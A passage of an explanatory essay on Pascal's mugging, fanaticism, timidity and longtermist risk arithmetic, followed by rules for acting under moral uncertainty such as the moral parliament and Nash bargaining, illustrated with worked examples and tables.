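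Ordinary risk aversion only means that the mugger has to offer more. Suppose Pascal's utility grows as the square root of the number of happy days. The offer of 10¹⁸ days then has an expected utility of 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁶, far less than that of the wallet, but an offer of 10³⁴ days is worth ten wallets. Discounting the future works better, because at 3% a year an endless happy life is worth only about 34 undiscounted years. But discounting doesn't help against Yudkowsky's stranger, who could kill all his victims tomorrow.

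The philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom in 2009 that Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows. Pascal is safe from every offer only if his credence that he will receive *x* days stays below 1/*x*. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic whatever the amount, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic exists. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test Baumann's idea. Their Pascal says his credence in receiving *x* days is 1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)), which makes any single promise worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger's boss then says that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. If each promises 40 days and is as credible as the first, the total is worth about 42,000 days. Pascal can switch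 to a credence that falls exponentially, but his only reason to do so is to keep his wallet.

The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* reproduces a comment on Yudkowsky's post in which the economist Robin Hanson suggested a less arbitrary penalty. He proposed assuming that whether very many people get hurt has little correlation with what "any random person claims to be able to effect". One argument for this resembles the self-sampling assumption. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one in N of the people concerned can be the one who decides, so the chance that you are that person shrinks as fast as the stakes grow.

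This penalty does not clearly cover Bostrom's version, where all the happy days go to Pascal himself. The penalty also makes some claims almost impossible to prove. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* discusses a case called Pascal's Muggle, in which a stranger offers to help a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and you give this a probability of about one in a googolplex. Evidence that made the claim a trillion trillion times more credible would still leave its probability negligible, so you would have to go on disbelieving the stranger whatever miracles you saw.

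Pascal could instead put an upper limit on value. If no number of happy days can be worth more to him than a million wallets, the mugger's offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶, or a ten-billionth of a wallet. Such a limit is fairly plausible for one person's extra days, but harder to accept for other people's lives, and harder still for suffering. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that additional years of bad life don't seem to become any less bad as they add up.

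Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. He called this *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who recommended it in a 1714 letter. But any event becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he has almost no chance of knocking Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second, but Pascal is still right to step back. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. Repeated risks remain a problem, because someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances of death will run such a risk for a penny. After a million of these bargains, they would have a 63% chance of being dead, and would otherwise have £10,000. They could avoid this by judging the whole series at once, but then they couldn't tell whether a risk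 is negligible without knowing what other risks they will take.

Monton also argued that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and we live only once. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, grants that this has some force when only your own life is at stake, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. Over enough of those decisions, even gambles with a small chance of success work out well overall.

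Hiller and Hasan's own solution keeps expected value theory intact. Another being from the Seventh Dimension, the mugger's supposed home, might reward Pascal for *keeping* his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger rewarding him for handing it over, so the two possibilities cancel, much as rival gods do in a common reply to the original wager. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's promise does not make his reward the more likely one, because a being with such powers would hardly need to pester people for their wallets, so the request is itself evidence that he is lying.

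This seems the best reply to the mugger, but it works only if the possibilities balance very closely. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, a difference in probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is worth as much as the wallet, and a larger offer would need a closer balance. Barrett makes a similar point about infinite rewards in *In Defence of Moderation*, saying it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances always cancelled exactly. If they favour keeping the wallet, Pascal keeps it, but his decision still depends on a tiny probability.

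### The devil's tickets

Doubts about the mugger's honesty don't help when the probabilities are known. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with ten times as many years and a slightly smaller chance of working, and then keeps making the same kind of offer. In their version, each swap cuts the chance by 0.1%, and after 50,000 swaps it is below 1 in 10²¹. Here is what happens if each swap cuts it by 1% of its current value:

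| Swaps | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 23,000 |

Each swap looks like a good deal, but together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

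- **Recklessness.** For any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. This is nearly the same as what Wilkinson and others call *fanaticism*.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

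They set the third option aside. Limits on value and Nicolausian discounting are both forms of timidity, which has odd results of its own. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a new version, the chance of winning is the same, but 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer life in the other 1% of wins. After a thousand changes in all, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the other 1% of wins save no one. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, although every change looked like a clear improvement.

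Timidity also makes distant events matter in strange ways. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, and many wonderful lives in other galaxies have already brought it close to that limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty has only trivial value.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the paradox less seriously. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can rationally set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as it does when values are huge. This may be sensible advice for someone who meets the devil, but they must still either stop swapping at some point or carry on. Anyone who wants a reason for stopping at one ticket and not the next still faces the same three options.

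### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but gives the intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. For instance, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

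Wilkinson's arguments don't assume expected value theory. One starts by supposing that fanaticism is false and that, for example, no payoff at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 100 lives for certain. If some vast payoff at those odds is still better than a smaller certain good, such as saving one life, then multiplying both payoffs by 100 changes the verdict, although the two choices have the same structure. If instead no payoff at those odds is better than even a trivial certain good, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. The first result seems easier to accept, since it is not obviously irrational to be more cautious when more is at stake. Wilkinson disagrees, because he assumes that each extra life adds the same value however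 many there already are.

He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, help decide which of their options is better. Beckstead and Thomas make a very similar complaint about distant galaxies. Both arguments rely on *separability*, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when you add the same distant lives to each.

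In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) shows that separability causes problems when a lottery has infinitely many possible results. The lotteries in the example depend on how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. Lottery W creates two lives if it takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer for each result: one, three, seven and so on. W is clearly better than X or Y. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

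Now let all the lotteries depend on the same tosses, with one extra coin for X and Y. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. This gives both the right probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. If W creates four lives, for example, X and Y create one and seven, for a total of eight. So the two Ws can't be better if only the number of lives matters.

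A defender of fanaticism could apply separability only to lotteries with finitely many results. Russell finds that these restricted principles, with some stronger assumptions, support fanaticism, while the general ones count against it. But the restriction is hard to justify. Distant galaxies seemed irrelevant because we can't affect them, which has nothing to do with how many results a lottery has. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks all the consistent views are very strange.

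Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's original wager. Barrett notes that, with minimal further assumptions, fanaticism makes any chance of infinite value better than the certainty of any finite value, so a fanatic should spend their life pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. Some philosophers argue that even people who give fanaticism only some credence will end up acting on it. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends this claim.

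### From the alley to the far future

Four years after his dialogue, Bostrom (2013) made a serious argument with a similar structure in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that a billion people could live on the Earth for another billion years, which allows for about 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a hundred million lives. If future minds could run on computers, his estimate rose to 10⁵² lives. He wrote that even with a 1% credence in that number, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives, though his inputs give 10³⁰. One might therefore argue, he wrote, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives.

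In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a mugger uses this argument to get a free drink. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity, and that a brewery will finish the vaccine only if someone buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the story about the pint a credence of one in a million, so the credence that both are true is one in a quadrillion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

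Pascal buys it, and the mugger warns him he will now be mugged every waking moment "by the future of humanity itself". For example, driving to one shop instead of another might cause a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that an equally silly story about the other shop cancels this one out, but the mugger says the two stories won't be exactly equally likely. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks cancel out, and reject Balfour's conclusion.

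Balfour's Pascal also objects that humanity would probably go extinct later anyway. Thorstad (2023) develops this point against Bostrom in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction must average less than about 2 in a million per century. But many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and someone reduces only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸. If humanity gets through this century, it lasts about five centuries on average, counting this one. At a billion lives per century, the reduction is worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million. Longtermists can reply that the risk may soon fall to a permanently low level. If they have a 1% credence that it will be close to zero after this century, the value rises to about a million lives.

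A common defence of longtermism is that the risks it aims to reduce, unlike the chance that the mugger has magic powers, are not tiny. Bostrom cites typical estimates of 10–20% for existential risk this century. But a large risk doesn't mean that one person can do much about it. Thorstad discusses a model in which $250 billion spent on biosecurity reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The model's estimates of that risk range from 2% per century down to 1.6 in a million. If the benefit is proportional to the money spent, a donor who gives $2,500 lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹² on the highest estimate and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the lowest, which is close to the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise.

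The donor has one advantage over Pascal, which is that donations add up. If a hundred million people each gave $2,500, they would together lower the risk by between 1 in 5,000 and about 1 in 60 million, whereas the mugger would be no more likely to have magic if the same number of people handed over their wallets. Kokotajlo (2018) says in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is difficult to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining voting, wearing a seatbelt and building safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

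## Acting when unsure which moral theory is true

Pascal was unsure whether the mugger had magic powers, which is a question of fact. People can also be unsure about morality. Someone may know how a pig lived and died and still not know whether it is wrong to eat it. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty* and ask what a person should do while still unsure.

Some philosophers think the question of how to act under moral uncertainty has no interesting answer, because what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on which ones you believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. Its opponents reply that people have to make decisions without being able to look up the true principles. A person can also be unsure which rule for handling moral uncertainty is right, and then unsure how to handle that,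 which threatens a regress. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rival rules eventually agree as the person moves up these levels of uncertainty.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the main rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four theories. Three are forms of utilitarianism that count, respectively, the welfare of humans only, of all vertebrates, and of all animals, including clams. The fourth is an absolute rule against eating pork.

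| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Chance that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

Under *My Favourite Theory*, a person follows the theory they have most credence in, so Kira orders the pork pie. But the result depends on how she counts theories. Suppose someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it. Each version gets only 9%, so they should follow egoism, even if all ten versions agree that doing so is wrong.

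Under *My Favourite Option*, a person picks the option most likely to be permissible, which for Kira is the linguine. Her choice no longer depends on how she counts theories, but the rule doesn't account for how wrong an option might be, so an act with a 49% chance of being an atrocity beats one with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong.

The most popular rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, where choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours an option. The rule works like maximising expected value, with your credences in the theories as the probabilities. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is a book-length defence of this approach.

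Newberry and Ord give no numbers for Kira but think this rule would plausibly favour the curry. If she orders curry instead of linguine, she loses some enjoyment, which matters on the three utilitarian theories (80% of her credence), but she spares the clams, which matters only on Animal Welfare (10%). The curry is therefore better than the linguine if the harm to the clams is more than eight times as bad as her lost enjoyment. For the curry to be better than the pork pie, the harm to the pig need only be more than twice as bad as the lost enjoyment, because 40% of her credence is in theories on which it matters. The rule against pork also counts against the pie.

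This calculation assumes that all three forms of utilitarianism give Kira's enjoyment the same value. That is reasonable, since they disagree only about which other animals count. But there is no similar way to convert the wrongness of breaking an absolute rule against pork into units of enjoyment. This is the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*. Some philosophers propose that all moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness, though this isn't obvious. Others adjust each theory's numbers so that they have the same spread. One version makes the gap between the best and worst available options equal for every theory, but the exchange rate between two theories then changes from one choice to the next. Another equalises the variance across all possible options, which requires a way to weight infinitely many of them. Many theories also don't seem to supply numbers at all; Kantians,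 for example, don't say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

Expected choiceworthiness can also lead to fanaticism. Consider a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone with very little credence in this theory might still have to arrange their life around it.

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, a rule that avoids comparisons between moral theories, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) he no longer recommends it. The rule can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, than the opposite choices according to every theory they have any credence in. He finds the same fault in My Favourite Option and in the method of equal variances.

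### The parliament

Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom described it as a kind of metaphor that was probably not exactly right. Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account in an FHI technical report. In 2010, MacAskill introduced a related idea, the analogy between moral uncertainty and the theory of how groups make collective choices.

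In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates decide what you should do:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it. In a parliament of 100, Kira's theories get 40, 30, 10 and 20. A theory therefore can't gain influence by attaching enormous numbers to its claims, and ten versions of utilitarianism with nine delegates each are as strong as one version with 90.
2. The delegates bargain. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. This lets a small group win on the issues it cares about most by giving way on others. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risk.
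3. The delegates vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Under ordinary majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. If they think those 49 votes carry a 49% chance of defeat, they have a reason to make concessions.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates don't know this. It avoids the risk that a random draw will select something almost nobody supports.

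Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, while nobody strongly opposes the curry.

The deception in the last step has a drawback, however. Suppose the talks fail, and the No Pork delegates vote for curry along with those from Animal Welfare. The result is 40 votes for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. The delegates think the pie has a 40% chance, but it is certain to win. If the 60 who oppose it had known the real rule, they could have united to defeat it. And where no compromise exists, a theory with 51% of the credence still determines the choice every time.

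The older rules can also be described as parliaments. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has all the power. Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, each delegate scores every option, and the option with the highest total wins. The moral parliament adds bargaining, which neither of these rules allows.

### Cycles and bundles

Newberry and Ord think the most serious theoretical problem is that the parliament's verdicts can form a cycle. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, which rank three options from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If only A and B are available, two-thirds of the delegates vote for A. Two-thirds also prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Someone who started with B could therefore pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, ending up where they began with less money. Newberry and Ord think accepting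 such cycles is almost necessary to avoid fanaticism, and cite Beckstead's early work on the choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity.

The verdict also depends on how many decisions the delegates consider at once. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give an example in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The first number in each cell is the value under utilitarianism, and the second is the value under commonsense morality.

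| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Utilitarians care far more about the donation than the killing, while commonsense moralists do the opposite. If delegates consider both decisions together, they can agree that Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on either theory. If they consider each decision separately, they can't trade, and on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model Jenny should toss a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 on both theories.

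Putting every decision of a lifetime to the parliament at once is the obvious remedy, but it is impractical because nobody could work out the result and the delegates would have to plan for every way the person's credences might change. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. They also admit that the procedure is underspecified. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, every voting method has some theoretical defect, and a complete specification might be about as hard to find as the ideal form of government.

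### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise by dropping the vote and using a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It requires a *no-deal point*, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For each theory, take the amount by which an option improves on the no-deal point and raise it to the power of your credence in the theory. Then multiply the results together. With two theories, credences p₁ and p₂, option values u₁ and u₂, and no-deal values d₁ and d₂, this gives

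(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

The best option is the one with the highest product, among those that are at least as good as no deal on both theories.

Suppose you have 60% credence in a theory that puts people first and 40% in one that puts animals first. You can fund a clinic, an animal sanctuary or a joint project. The clinic is worth 10 on the people-first theory and 0 on the animals-first theory, the sanctuary is worth 0 on the people-first theory and 10 on the animals-first theory, and the joint project is worth 5 on each. The no-deal point is 0 for both theories. The table also shows what happens if the animals-first theory turns out to count insects, which makes all its numbers a million times larger.

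| | Expected choiceworthiness | With animals-first numbers × 1,000,000 | Nash product | With animals-first numbers × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | **6** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctuary | 4 | **4,000,000** | 0 | 0 |
| Joint project | 5 | 2,000,003 | **5** | **about 1,256** |

Expected choiceworthiness is highest for the clinic at first and for the sanctuary after the change. The joint project has the highest Nash product both times, because multiplying one theory's values by a million multiplies every product by the same factor. Even a fairly poor compromise can have the highest Nash product. If the joint project were worth only 4 on each theory, it would still have the highest Nash product of the three, although no credences or exchange rate would make it maximise expected choiceworthiness.

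The joint project wins only if the choice is limited to those three options, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries. A lottery with a 60% chance of the clinic and a 40% chance of the sanctuary is worth 6 and 4, giving a Nash product of 5.10, which narrowly beats the joint project. To beat every lottery, the project would have to be worth at least 6 on each theory. They see a deeper problem in that the Nash product treats splitting money between two causes as equivalent to tossing a coin and giving everything to one, when both have the same expected value on each theory. Many people who are torn between two causes want to split their money and would not be equally happy with the coin toss.

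The result also depends on the no-deal point, and moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. The no-deal point could be the worst available result on each theory, a lottery that gives each theory its favourite option with a probability equal to your credence in it, or simply doing nothing. Here is how the choice between the clinic, the sanctuary and the joint project changes:

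| Value of no deal (people-first, animals-first) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 (the worst result on each theory) | Joint project |
| 6, 4 (the 60/40 lottery) | No agreement, so the lottery stands |
| 0, −10 (doing nothing is terrible for animals) | Clinic |
| −10, 0 (doing nothing is terrible for people) | Sanctuary |

A negotiator who has more to lose from a breakdown has to accept worse terms, so bargaining doesn't completely rule out fanaticism. Suppose your credence in the animals-first theory is only 1%, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0 on that theory. The sanctuary still beats the clinic and every lottery between them if failing to reach a deal is worth less than −990 on the people-first theory. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they leave the question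 open.

### Dividing the money

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) choose a no-deal point that makes dividing the money the default. In one example, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar given to a soup kitchen, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. A dollar for deworming has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 2.6 for the soup kitchen, so maximising expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should instead give 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to the soup kitchen. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna seem to use a similar approach to give away billions of dollars.

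In their "moral marketplace", an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in that theory. Each representative spends their own share unless they agree on a trade that benefits both. Suppose Jane instead splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours contraception. If each representative spends half the money on their preferred programme, the two programmes cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend all the money on those.

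This also limits fanaticism, because someone with 0.1% credence in a religion gives 0.1% of their money to saving souls, however valuable a soul is supposed to be.

This approach works less well when the choice can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. If the representatives can't agree, the result is then the 60/40 lottery between the clinic and the sanctuary. The people-first representative rejects the joint project because it is worth 5 and the lottery is worth 6. You can then either run the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it, which here is funding the clinic. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, running the lottery means a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

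Their partial answer to the problem of bundling is that Jenny should consider together everything she can decide now. She can easily decide about the killing and the donation at once, so she should make the trade. This seems right for choices that arise together, but it doesn't help if she learns about the donation a year after the killing.

Some recent work on general bargaining theory counts against the Nash product. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither Nash's solution nor its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is consistent with rational group preferences. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends scoring each option from 0 for no deal to 1 for the best available result, and adding up the scores. Weighted by credence, with no deal worth 0 on both theories, the clinic gets 0.6, the joint project 0.5 and the sanctuary 0.4. Multiplying one theory's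 numbers by a million doesn't change these results, because the scores are rescaled to the same range. So a rule can resist inflated numbers without favouring compromise. But this method is close to expected choiceworthiness with equalised ranges, and it shares the drawback that the exchange rate between theories depends on which options are available.

*Accounting for Context* (2026), which concerns aligning AI systems with human values, considers cases where credences in moral theories shift with the situation. It proves that a broad class of rules can then go against a verdict that all the theories share. For example, suppose one theory scores two acts at 8 and 9, and another scores them at 1 and 2. Both theories rank the second act higher. But if the context leads someone to judge the first act by the first theory and the second act by the second theory, the first act wins by 8 to 2.

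Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has raised a puzzle about hypothetical trades between delegates. Suppose you were once unsure whether the universe could support unlimited computation, and so an unlimited number of happy minds, or only a limited amount. Your utilitarian delegates would gladly have given up their influence in a limited universe for more influence in an unlimited one, where far more was at stake, and your egoist delegates would have accepted. Physicists now think the limit is real, though enormous. If you should act as if the delegates had made that deal, you should now largely ignore utilitarianism, even though your credence in it hasn't changed and the future could still contain an astronomical number of lives. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject this argument. But if the deal doesn't count, you pass up a trade that every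 delegate would have wanted before you knew which kind of universe you were in.
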